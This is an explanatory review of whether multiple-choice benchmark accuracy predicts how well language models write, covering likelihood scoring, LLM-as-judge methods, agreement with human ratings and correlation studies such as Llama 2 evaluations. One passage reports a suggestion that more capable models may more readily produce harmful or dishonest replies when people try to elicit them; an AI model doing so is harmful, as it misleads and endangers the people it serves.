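# Does classification accuracy predict how well a language model writes? The evidence from LLM-as-judge studies

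## What accuracy and generation quality mean, and how one could predict the other

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. People mostly use these models to write things such as explanations, summaries, advice and letters. However, developers and public leaderboards often rank them by classification accuracy, the share of questions on which a model picks the correct option from a fixed list. The usual test is MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and mostly gives four options per question. Each question has one keyed answer, so scoring the test takes no judgement, while scoring free text takes a good deal. It would therefore be convenient if accuracy predicted writing quality, but researchers disagree about how well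 it does.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave two models an MMLU question and then a follow-up of a kind MMLU doesn't include. They first asked what happens if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds in the secondary market. The options were that the money supply rises, falls or stays the same, or that the discount rate changes, and they told the models to output only the answer. The follow-up had no options. In it, they asked how this affects the user's daily life and requested three examples.

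LLaMA-13B, which was trained only to continue text, answered the exam question with the right fact but named no option. Its answer to the follow-up was a list of three variations on "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B, which the same team made by training LLaMA-13B further on conversations, chose the correct option, A, and answered the follow-up with a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. Both models had evidently learned the fact that the question tests, but only Vicuna gave a useful follow-up answer, though it warned that bond purchases may push mortgage rates up, when they normally push them down.

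### Three ways to read off a multiple-choice answer

An MMLU score depends on how the tester gets an answer from the model. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing models, compares three methods of doing this on the same questions.

In letter scoring, the prompt contains the question and the four lettered options and ends with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up only the tokens A, B, C and D and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. In one of Hugging Face's illustrations, the most likely next word is "Zygote", which is not among the options, but the model still gets the point because the correct letter is more probable than the other three.

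In text scoring, the tester computes the probability of each option's full wording. The model gives a probability for each token in the option, given the tokens before it, and the tester multiplies these probabilities (in practice, adds their logarithms). Text scoring and letter scoring are both forms of likelihood scoring, in which the tester compares probabilities and the model writes nothing.

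Multiplying has an awkward side effect. Every extra token brings in another factor below one, so long options tend to lose whatever they say. The usual remedy is to normalise for length, by dividing the summed logarithm by the number of tokens or characters. Take a question that Hugging Face quotes from MMLU, on how glucose gets into a muscle cell, with probabilities invented for the purpose:

| Option | Probability of its letter | Tokens in its text | Average probability per token | Probability of the whole text |
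|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 (correct) | 0.50 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.0007 |
| B. only in the presence of insulin | 0.30 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.0018 |
| C. via hexokinase | 0.12 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.0080 |
| D. via monocarboxylic acid transporters | 0.05 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

Letter scoring picks A, the correct answer. Text scoring without normalisation picks C, the shortest option. Normalising per token, which takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, ranks A first and C last. Such differences occur with real models too. In Hugging Face's comparison, LLaMA-65B scored 0.636 on MMLU by letter and 0.488 by text.

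No normalisation is neutral. *multiple choice normalization*, a note by EleutherAI, the research group behind a popular testing program, points out that dividing by the number of tokens gives different scores to two models that split words differently, even if both assign every string the same likelihood. The group's program therefore divides by the number of bytes. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often over-corrects, favouring long options.

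The wording of the options can also change which one a model ranks highest. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America. It ranks "USA" above "Canada", but ranks "Canada" higher when "USA" is rewritten as "U.S. of A." The model has assigned probability for the correct answer to more common wordings that are not among the options. One correction subtracts an option's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with the question, so the score measures how much the question raised it.

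Testers also differ in what they show the model. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, describes a "cloze" version of text scoring in which the prompt contains only the question. For a question about what the Earth's core is made of, the tester tries "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" in turn after "Answer:". The format cannot handle an option such as "none of the above", because the model never sees the alternatives.

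In the remaining method, the model writes its choice and the tester searches the reply for the option it names. An answer of "Zygote" now gets no credit. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, use this method as the reference for checking the other two because it is closest to ordinary use. It is still quite different from open-ended generation, in which the model writes free text in reply to a prompt that lists no options and usually allows many good replies.

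### Base models and instruction-tuned models

LLaMA-13B is a base model, meaning that its developers trained it only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model such as Vicuna is a base model trained further to answer requests. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the usual two steps of this further training. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token objective. Then people rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model to predict those rankings and adjust the language model so that responses with high predicted rankings become more probable.

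A base model treats an instruction as text to continue. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a tuned version of the base model GPT-3, and compared the two. In one published sample, the prompt was to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang, while InstructGPT began telling the story. GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation, since a line like that on a web page could well be one item in a list of exercises.

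The same base model can do well on a multiple-choice exam, because the tester supplies nearly everything it lacks. The prompt fixes the format, often with five solved examples before the question, and likelihood scoring limits the answer to four candidates. The model doesn't have to recognise a request, start a reply, stay on topic or stop. Gu and colleagues see this as a reason to use such tests, because small base models and models early in training give less useful signals on tasks that require writing, and a developer still has to choose which model to tune.

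Tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of GPT-3's original training, so OpenAI described it as a process that "unlocks" abilities the model already had. Even so, OpenAI's labellers preferred the replies of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, reach a similar interpretation from 95 models. They turned each option into a plain statement and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability. Tuning made little difference to scores on this test. When the models had to answer a prompt, accuracy rose steeply with size, and it overtook the statement scores at smaller sizes in tuned models than in base models. The researchers conclude that tuning mainly improves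 the interface between a model's preferences and its answers. In a control experiment, however, ordinary likelihood scoring that included the question and options improved with size much as prompted answering did. A base model's MMLU score therefore reflects some skill with the exam format as well as knowledge.

### The parts of generation quality

"Quality" covers at least four things: instruction following, coherence, correctness and helpfulness. Instruction following is doing the requested task in the requested form. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) provides good working definitions of the other three in its guidelines for about 200 human annotators, who rated each from 0 to 4. A coherent reply is consistent with itself, has logic a person can follow, and does not repeat itself. A correct reply contains no mistakes or made-up information and covers everything the instruction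 required. Helpfulness is how useful the reply is overall. *HelpSteer* has no separate scale for instruction following and counts much of it as correctness, so its "correctness" is broader than getting the facts right.

A response can do well on one part of quality and badly on another. One of the worked examples for the annotators asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage on blue light and eye damage. One reply copies the passage's opening sentence and scores 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka makes the same point with a request to summarize a report in three bullets. One response is accurate but leaves out the main limitation, another covers everything but uses five bullets, and a third is neat but gets a number wrong. A single score would not show which of these faults a response had.

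A multiple-choice exam directly tests only one part of generation quality, the factual side of correctness. Lyu and colleagues argue that it cannot capture clarity or helpfulness, and that nobody can turn a request for a story into a multiple-choice question. Exam scores can predict the other parts only indirectly, if whatever makes a model good at the exam also tends to make it write well. Studies differ in which part they measure, and many report one overall score from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare replies.

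### Three senses of "predict"

Someone choosing among twenty models wants to know whether the ones with higher accuracy also write better. This is a question of prediction across models, and a leaderboard can lead readers to assume that they do.

A developer may instead want to know whether steady accuracy after a change to a single model means that its writing has held steady too. The change may be more training, or compression, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) apply a related check to benchmarks in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* They save 26 small models at intervals during training and measure how closely each model's score rises with the amount of training. A score that doesn't follow known progress in one model is a poor way to judge changes to that model, even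 if it ranks different models well.

In the narrowest sense, accuracy predicts generation quality if a model that picks the right option for a question also writes the right answer to it. Lyu and colleagues distinguish accuracy from agreement, the share of questions on which two methods yield the same option. The distinction matters because two methods can be equally accurate and still disagree on most questions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right by letter scoring and 60 right in writing, it may have got as few as 20 right both ways.

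Evidence for one of these claims does not settle the others. Models differ greatly in size and training data, and both can improve accuracy and writing together, which produces a strong correlation across models. Compressing a single model leaves its training history unchanged, so that common cause no longer varies. Compression might preserve the order of the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters and still make its long replies drift off topic. Accuracy and writing quality could also disagree on individual questions even if accuracy ranks models perfectly, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

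### Correlation

Claims about ranking and tracking usually come as a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's coefficient, r, measures how closely pairs of scores fall on a straight line. For each model, take the distance of its accuracy x from the average accuracy and the distance of its writing score y from the average writing score, and multiply the two. Add up the products, then divide by a term that removes the units:

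r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Spearman's coefficient, ρ, discards the distances and compares ranks. With n models, no ties, and d for the difference between a model's two ranks, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]. Here are five invented models:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Writing score (1–10) | Rank by accuracy | Rank by writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 3.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 60 | 7.0 | 4 | 3 |
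| R | 65 | 8.0 | 3 | 1 |
| S | 70 | 6.0 | 2 | 4 |
| T | 75 | 7.5 | 1 | 2 |

Pearson's r is 0.87, while Spearman's ρ is 0.50, since the squared rank differences add up to 10. Pearson's r is higher because model P is far behind on both measures and so has a large effect on the fitted line. Without P, r falls to −0.08 and ρ to exactly 0, so accuracy does not predict writing quality among the four models that anyone would consider using.

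The same thing can happen when scores bunch together at the top. Across the replies in HelpSteer, coherence correlated with helpfulness at r = 0.63. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor dataset built largely from stronger models' replies. In that dataset, the correlation fell to 0.50, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. The researchers attributed the weaker correlation for coherence to the rise in its average rating, from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4. Readers presumably disliked muddled replies as much as before, but the new dataset contained fewer of them.

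## How LLM judges score open-ended text and how often people agree with them

Ratings like those in HelpSteer take many hours of human work, so researchers have long looked for methods that take less. The older approach compares a reply with a reference text that a person wrote. BLEU, a metric for machine translation, measures how many of the reply's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, a metric for summaries, mostly measures how many of the reference's words and sequences occur in the reply.

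Metrics that count the words a reply shares with a reference answer can score a wrong reply above a right one. Suppose the reference answer to a question about the Federal Reserve is "Bond purchases push interest rates down, so mortgages get cheaper." The reply "Bond purchases push interest rates up, so mortgages get costlier" shares eight of its ten words with the reference, even though it is wrong. A correct reply, "Home loans cost less because borrowing becomes cheaper," shares only one of its eight. Overlap is more useful in translation, where the source sentence limits how much good answers can differ, than for open-ended prompts. Later metrics such as BERTScore compare meanings instead of spellings, but *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) notes that they too may miss factual errors and ignored instructions.

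### How a judge produces a verdict

The alternative is to have an LLM judge the replies. In the pairwise prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote, the judge gets a user's question and two replies, labelled A and B. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. The judge must explain its view, then end with a fixed code for A, B or a tie that a program can read. Judges often favour a reply because of its position, so the team ran each comparison in both orders, counted a win only if the same reply won twice, and treated contradictory verdicts as ties.

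Comparing every pair of models takes many judgments, since 20 models make 190 pairs for each prompt. In single-reply grading, the judge scores one reply at a time from 1 to 10, so adding a model means grading only that model's replies. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that this method can miss small differences, and that scores may shift if the tester changes the judge.

Both methods can go wrong when a question has a right answer. One of the team's examples is the cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. GPT-4 solved this correctly by itself. When it judged a reply that gave $295, it listed the same three subtotals, added them up to $295 and called the reply correct. The team then tested it on ten maths questions in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before judging reduced this to six. Reference-guided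 grading reduced it to three. Here the judge also gets a reference answer, in this case one that GPT-4 had written earlier without seeing the replies. (Answer matching is a narrower task, in which the model only checks whether a reply means the same as a known correct answer.)

References can help even with writing that has no single right answer. In *RAVEL* (2026), a judge compared pairs of model-written texts and preferred the same text as human raters 92% of the time when models had written a whole piece from scratch. The researchers also tested the judge with parts of its prompt removed and found that the high-quality reference helped most, improving this result by 36%.

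The remaining method is to grade against a rubric, a list of what a good reply should do. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real users' chats, has a separate checklist of five to ten questions for each task. One user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit's economic impact, with ancient Indian historical references. The checklist for that task includes questions about the length, the language, the amount of data and the Indian references. The judge works through the checklist before scoring a reply or choosing between two.

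Some benchmarks give credit only if a reply passes every item on its rubric, which magnifies the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of satisfied items, a reply that satisfies all ten items on a rubric will pass only 74% of the time. For this reason, *Legal Research Bench* (2026) uses a judge that wrongly passed items about as often as it wrongly failed them, although a stricter judge agreed with experts slightly more.

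### From verdicts to ratings

Scores for single replies can simply be averaged. Pairwise verdicts are usually converted into a win rate, which is the number of wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of comparisons. A model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 60%.

A win rate depends on the opponents, so leaderboards often use the Bradley–Terry model instead. It assigns each language model a strength s, such that

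P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A program assigns each model a strength, choosing the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. If model A is 1.5 times as strong as B, it should win 60% of their comparisons. If B is also 1.5 times as strong as C, then A is 2.25 times as strong as C and should win 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them directly. Elo ratings put these strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%.

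Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, rates models using human votes. A user enters any prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, votes for one and then learns which models they were. The same team's MT-Bench has 80 fixed two-turn prompts, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it with every sentence starting with the letter A. A judge scores each turn from 1 to 10, and a model's result is the average of all 160 scores.

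### The first large comparison with human votes

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a judge could replace human voters. They collected replies to the 80 MT-Bench prompts from six models. Three were commercial (Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), and the others were LLaMA-13B and two tuned versions of it, Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B. Then 58 labellers, mostly graduate students whom the team counted as experts, compared pairs of replies and cast about 3,000 votes. The team defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. These are the results for the first turn:

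| | GPT-4 and an expert | Two experts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The 85% figure excludes 484 of the 1,343 comparisons (36%) because the expert or GPT-4 called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the replies was swapped. These presumably include many of the cases in which the replies were about equally good.

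GPT-4 agreed with experts more often than they agreed with each other, which can happen if individual experts have quirks that the judge lacks. If each expert sides with the majority 90% of the time, independently of the others, two experts will agree on 82% of questions, while a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with each expert on 90%. So the result suggests that GPT-4 was close to the typical opinion, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 judges quality better than an expert does.

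A further test used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with users on 87% of non-tied votes and 64% when ties were included, so the agreement wasn't limited to graduate students or the MT-Bench prompts.

Excluding ties, judges and people agreed about 70% of the time when the two models had similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time when the win rates differed most. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to the untuned LLaMA-13B, so easy comparisons raised the average. People who consult a leaderboard more often choose between models with similar win rates.

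As a rough calculation, suppose people prefer model A to model B in 55% of comparisons, and a judge that agrees with them 70% of the time reverses their verdict at random in the other 30%. The judge then prefers A in 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30, or 52%, of comparisons. MT-Bench has 80 prompts, but distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even split with the usual 95% confidence takes about 400 comparisons, and distinguishing 52% takes about 2,400.

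Adding prompts reduces only random errors. If the judge also consistently prefers longer replies, or replies from its own model family, and this lowers A's score by three percentage points, B will score higher however many prompts there are.

LLM judges also agree with each other less when the models they compare are similar. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), judges agreed least when comparing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B, two sizes of the same model, and most on less similar pairs, such as Gemini-3-Pro and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B.

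### Agreement on rankings

A judge can be wrong about many replies and still rank models well if its errors cancel out. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), two LLM judges' scores correlated at 0.67 for individual texts but at 0.96 when averaged by system. Both figures measure agreement between the judges, though, and the judges may have shared some mistakes.

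The best-known benchmarks of 2024 relied on agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings as evidence that they worked. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which consists of 500 demanding prompts from the Arena's users. The LLM judge first writes its own solution to the prompt, then compares the model's reply with one from an early version of GPT-4 and gives a verdict on a five-point scale. It judges each pair of replies in both orders, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model.

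The team compared Arena-Hard with MT-Bench on 20 leading models. MT-Bench's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the Arena's, which sounds excellent. But its 95% confidence intervals were so wide that they overlapped for most pairs of models, and it could separate only 22.6% of them. Arena-Hard separated 87.4%, with a correlation of 0.93. (The paper's headline figure of 98.6% comes from a version that adjusts both rankings for length and formatting.)

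These figures were for GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. On the same benchmark, the correlation fell to 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus as the judge and to 0.71 with Llama-3-70B. But Lin and colleagues tried three judges on WildBench and found that the choice hardly affected the ranking.

WildBench reports Pearson correlations with the Arena of 0.95 for single-reply scores and 0.98 for pairwise comparisons among the top six models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.95 runs from about 0.60 to 0.99 by the standard approximation. The correlations were similar, at 0.94 and 0.97, for all 14 models with complete data, but those models ranged from GPT-4-Turbo down to the far weaker Gemma-2B, and a wide range of ability tends to raise correlations.

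Standard benchmarks can also rank models in much the same order as the Arena, without anyone judging the models' writing. In *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had a model write 500 test prompts and then grade the replies. For English, the resulting ranking put 86% of model pairs in the same order as the Arena. Averaging the models' scores on standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests, put 83% of pairs in the Arena's order, and averaging their ranks on those tests put 89% in that order. A high correlation with the Arena's ranking is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell good replies from bad ones.

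A harder test came in November 2026. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five current models 4,000 pairs of replies on which Arena users had already voted. The replies came from nine systems. The researchers had predicted in advance that agreement on single verdicts would be low but that rankings would hold up, with a median Kendall's τ above 0.8. (Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.) The first part was right and the second was wrong:

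| Judge | Agreement with single votes (κ) | Agreement with the human ranking (τ) | Pairs in the same order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 |

Cohen's κ, in the second column, measures agreement corrected for chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If we use the guessing rates in the 2023 study as chance agreement, GPT-4's 85% agreement corresponds to a κ of 0.70 and its 66% to 0.49. All five judges scored far below both values.

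Some of the drop is due to the design. Han and Kim left out votes in which the user called a tie but kept the judges' ties, which made up between 12% and 22% of verdicts and always counted as disagreements. Each pair of replies also had a vote from only one user, who may have had unusual taste or not read carefully. Han and Kim cite a 2026 analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged the same replies. Even when all twelve chose the same one, the user agreed only 60.6% of the time. The judges may share a bias or single votes may be noisy, and one vote per pair isn't enough to tell which. The systems were probably also closer in quality than GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B were in 2023.

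Noise in the votes doesn't explain the differences between judges, because all five were compared against the same votes. Users had a statistically significant preference in 23 of the 33 pairs of systems they compared directly. Haiku and Flash-Lite each identified the preferred system in 22 of these. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant verdict on 14 and was right on seven, the rate expected by chance. More prompts would only make its seven wrong verdicts more statistically significant. The two best judges were cheap models, which Han and Kim take to mean that these models' preferences are closer to those of Arena voters, not that their verdicts are more correct.

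### Where agreement is high and where it is low

The results so far concern overall preference between chat replies. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of tasks. The researchers ran 11 models as judges on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with human annotations, mostly using the instructions given to the annotators. They measured agreement with κ for verdicts in categories and Spearman's ρ for graded scores. The table below shows some of the results for GPT-4o, the best judge on average. The last column shows how well individual raters matched the combined human rating, where the researchers could estimate it.

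| What the judge assessed | GPT-4o and people | One person and the group |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply follows an instruction better | κ = 0.84 | – |
| Steps in solutions to school maths problems | ρ = 0.82 | – |
| Quality of recipes | ρ = 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Whether a summary is true to its source | κ = 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Graded qualities of replies in casual chat (Persona Chat) | ρ = 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Yes-or-no qualities of replies in topical chat (Topical Chat) | κ = 0.05 | 0.58 |
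| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | κ = −0.24 | 0.27 |

The chat results are the most worrying for anyone measuring writing quality, because GPT-4o matched human ratings poorly even though people agreed reasonably well with each other about these replies. Its agreement with people on safety was worse than chance, though people agreed little with each other there either. All the judges also matched human ratings poorly on how engaging a text was. They agreed less with experts than with non-experts, and less on text by models than on text by people. The lower agreement on text by models matters here because judges in LLM evaluations always score text by models.

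The judges in JUDGE-BENCH are now old, but studies from 2026 show a similar split between tasks. Agreement is high when a judge can check a reply against something definite. For *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of factual recall, three graduate annotators labelled replies from four models. A GPT-5.6 judge matched their labels in 90% to 93% of cases and ranked the models in the same order. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge and the annotators decided whether replies violated a particular rubric item. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

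Some of the highest figures are weaker evidence of agreement with people than they appear. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answers supplied, and report 96.5% accuracy. They tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, treated a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the combinations gave it, and settled only 47 answers by hand. Any mistake that nearly all the judges made would have counted as correct. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, also found close agreement on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply was harmful, for the larger of the 37 models they tried. One person supplied all the labels, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed.

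Legal reasoning lies in between. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German law problems, the LLM judge's grades correlated at 0.76 with the average grades of human reviewers who didn't know who had written each solution. For whether the result was correct, the correlation was 0.76 on solutions written by people but 0.62 on those written by language models. Bavaresco and colleagues also found that LLM judges agree less with people when they grade text written by models.

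Agreement drops further when quality depends on taste or interpretation. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), raters and a judge scored three kinds of work that people had produced with a model's help. The judge matched the raters best on images, where there was a target to compare with, and less well on acronyms and outreach messages. The raters also agreed with each other less on those two, so the tasks were probably harder to score. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports bigger differences between judges. Three experts each compared outputs from AI research assistants, and GPT-5-Thinking matched their majority 75.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% for Claude-4-Sonnet.

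Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, show how such disagreements arise. Five models each wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers. One model interpreted the remark "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" as astonishment. Human raters gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't explicitly expressed astonishment. The judge also gave full marks for coherence to 59 of the 60 sentences that people rated, so its coherence score barely distinguishes them. The judge and the raters ranked the same two models lowest, but the judge ranked the raters' favourite, GPT-5.1, third. The overall rank correlation was 0.60, which could easily be due to chance with only five models.

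A judge can score consistently and still disagree with people, so running it several times can't replace comparing it with human ratings. Tiwari had two small models each score 300 replies three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of the replies and the other for 92%, but their correlations with human ratings were only 0.28 and 0.34. Those were weak judges scoring the output of a very weak model, so we can't assume that strong judges would correlate as poorly. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human ratings for each new task. According to a survey that Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite, fewer than 8% of language-processing papers that use an LLM judge explicitly do so.

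## The case that accuracy predicts generation quality

The case for using a cheap multiple-choice exam in place of human ratings or LLM judges starts from the observation that language models that are good at one task are usually good at others. A model trained longer on more text knows more facts, misreads fewer questions and strays from the point less often. These abilities help it both to answer exam questions and to write.

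Psychologists have a simple model of such patterns. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he put this down to a general factor that all the tests share. Applied to language models, with every quantity rescaled to a variance of 1, the idea is

accuracy = a × G + a part specific to the exam

writing quality = b × G + a part specific to writing

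where G is general ability. If the two specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between accuracy and writing quality is simply a × b. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, it is 0.72. With b = 0.3, it cannot exceed 0.3, however well the exam measures general ability. So the argument needs evidence that exams depend heavily on G and also that writing does. Correlations among exams bear only on a. To learn about b, someone has to measure the writing.

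### Four Llama 2 models and 2,104 annotators

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, did this on a large scale with human judges instead of an LLM. They studied Meta's four Llama 2 chat models, which have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained all four on two trillion tokens.

The researchers collected replies to 11,291 single prompts, plus 2,081 conversations of 3 to 15 turns. The topics included factual questions, code, reasoning, recommendations and creative writing. One prompt asked how to make minestrone soup, and another asked for a friendlier version of "I need you to stop parking in my space". The researchers paid 2,104 annotators to compare each Llama 2 reply or conversation with one from GPT-3.5 and mark their preference on a scale from 1 to 7. At least three people rated each pair, and the researchers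 averaged their ratings. The averages measure overall preference, so they don't separate correctness from coherence or helpfulness.

Each model also had 160 scores on standard benchmarks. About 87 of these came from tests in which the model picks an option, and 57 of the 87 were for individual MMLU subjects. For most of the others, the model wrote output that a program could check, such as the answer to a maths problem, a piece of code or a summary. The study is therefore about automatic tests in general, and classification accuracy accounts for a little over half of the scores.

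The researchers sorted the human ratings into 55 groups by type of request and correlated each group with each benchmark. The average correlation was strongly positive in every broad area. The benchmarks that correlated most strongly with the human ratings included several multiple-choice tests, among them MMLU's questions on nutrition and sociology and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But TriviaQA, which has written answers, was also near the top, and the second-best benchmark tests whether a model follows an instruction that goes against its default tendency. Some multiple-choice tests, such as COPA and SIQA, had little or no correlation with the ratings.

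Some types of request were exceptions too. Ratings for safety, and for conversations in which people tried to draw out dishonest or harmful replies, correlated negatively with most benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may more easily break rules against such replies, or that safety benchmarks may be poor. Correlations were near zero for language assistance and open question answering. The result for open question answering surprised the researchers because they had included datasets they describe as open question answering, such as OpenBookQA, which is a multiple-choice test despite its name.

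### What four models can show

A high correlation across four models is weak evidence of a relationship. If two sets of scores are unrelated and normally distributed, every value of r from −1 to 1 is equally likely with four models. A quarter of unrelated pairs will have an r above 0.5, and a tenth will have an r above 0.9 or below −0.9. For a single correlation to be significant at the usual 5% level, r has to exceed 0.95. Spearman's coefficient cannot be significant at that level with four models, because there are only 24 ways to rank them. Two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly and the same chance of being exact opposites, for a total of 8.3%.

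The study contains 8,800 correlations, but they all come from the same four models, which differ mainly in size. If scores on nutrition questions and ratings of career advice both rise steadily from the smallest model to the largest, they will correlate strongly with each other and just as strongly with the number of parameters. Larger Llama 2 models did better on most tests and in most kinds of conversation, but the data can't show whether a model's accuracy predicts the quality of its writing any better than its size does.

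Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed the table of correlations using singular value decomposition, which finds the smallest number of patterns that can reproduce a table. They found three, which they interpreted as general ability, a safety dimension and a dimension for specialised or context-dependent skills. But with only four models, Pearson correlations can't produce more than three patterns, whatever the tests measure. Pearson's r depends only on each model's distance from the average. If four models score 40, 50, 60 and 70, those distances are −15, −5, 5 and 15. The distances always add up to zero, so any three determine the fourth, and even random scores would give three patterns. Kendall's coefficient doesn't have this limit because it compares pairs of models, and it gave four patterns on the same data.

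The researchers then tried to predict human ratings from benchmark scores. They fitted a linear formula to three of the models and used it to predict the fourth's ratings, leaving out each model in turn. Most predictions were close to the actual ratings. However, the formula used about 150 benchmark scores and was fitted to only three models, so countless sets of weights would have fitted perfectly. Since scores on most of the benchmarks rise with model size, almost any sensible choice of weights would in effect predict the fourth model's ratings from its size and the trend among the other three.

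Schaeffer and colleagues warn against over-interpreting these predictions. They say the results may not carry over to other models or kinds of evaluation because the sample is small and the analysis assumes a linear relationship. They also draw no strong conclusions about which benchmarks matter most.

### Larger sets of models and human votes

Chatbot Arena provides human preferences for many more models. Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval*, tried to reproduce its ranking without asking anyone to vote. They extracted about two million user queries from web pages, then matched queries with the most similar questions in 18 existing benchmarks. This gave them 4,000 questions with known answers, and they selected 1,000 hard ones for MixEval-Hard.

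The two versions of MixEval had Spearman correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 with Arena ratings. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.96 means that two rankings put about 91% of pairs in the same order. Ni and colleagues estimate that rating one model in the Arena would cost about $2,900 if voters earned five cents each. MixEval is cheaper to run than MMLU, needing 6% of the time and money. Its scores are also stable. When the team rebuilt the test five times with mostly different questions, model scores had an average standard deviation of 0.36 percentage points.

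MixEval is only partly a multiple-choice test. At least 44% of its questions come from TriviaQA and DROP, where the model being tested writes a short answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo compares these answers with the correct ones and scores each from 0 to 1, which is a form of answer matching. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo only identifies the option the tested model chose. No model judges how good the writing is, and all the human votes come from the Arena.

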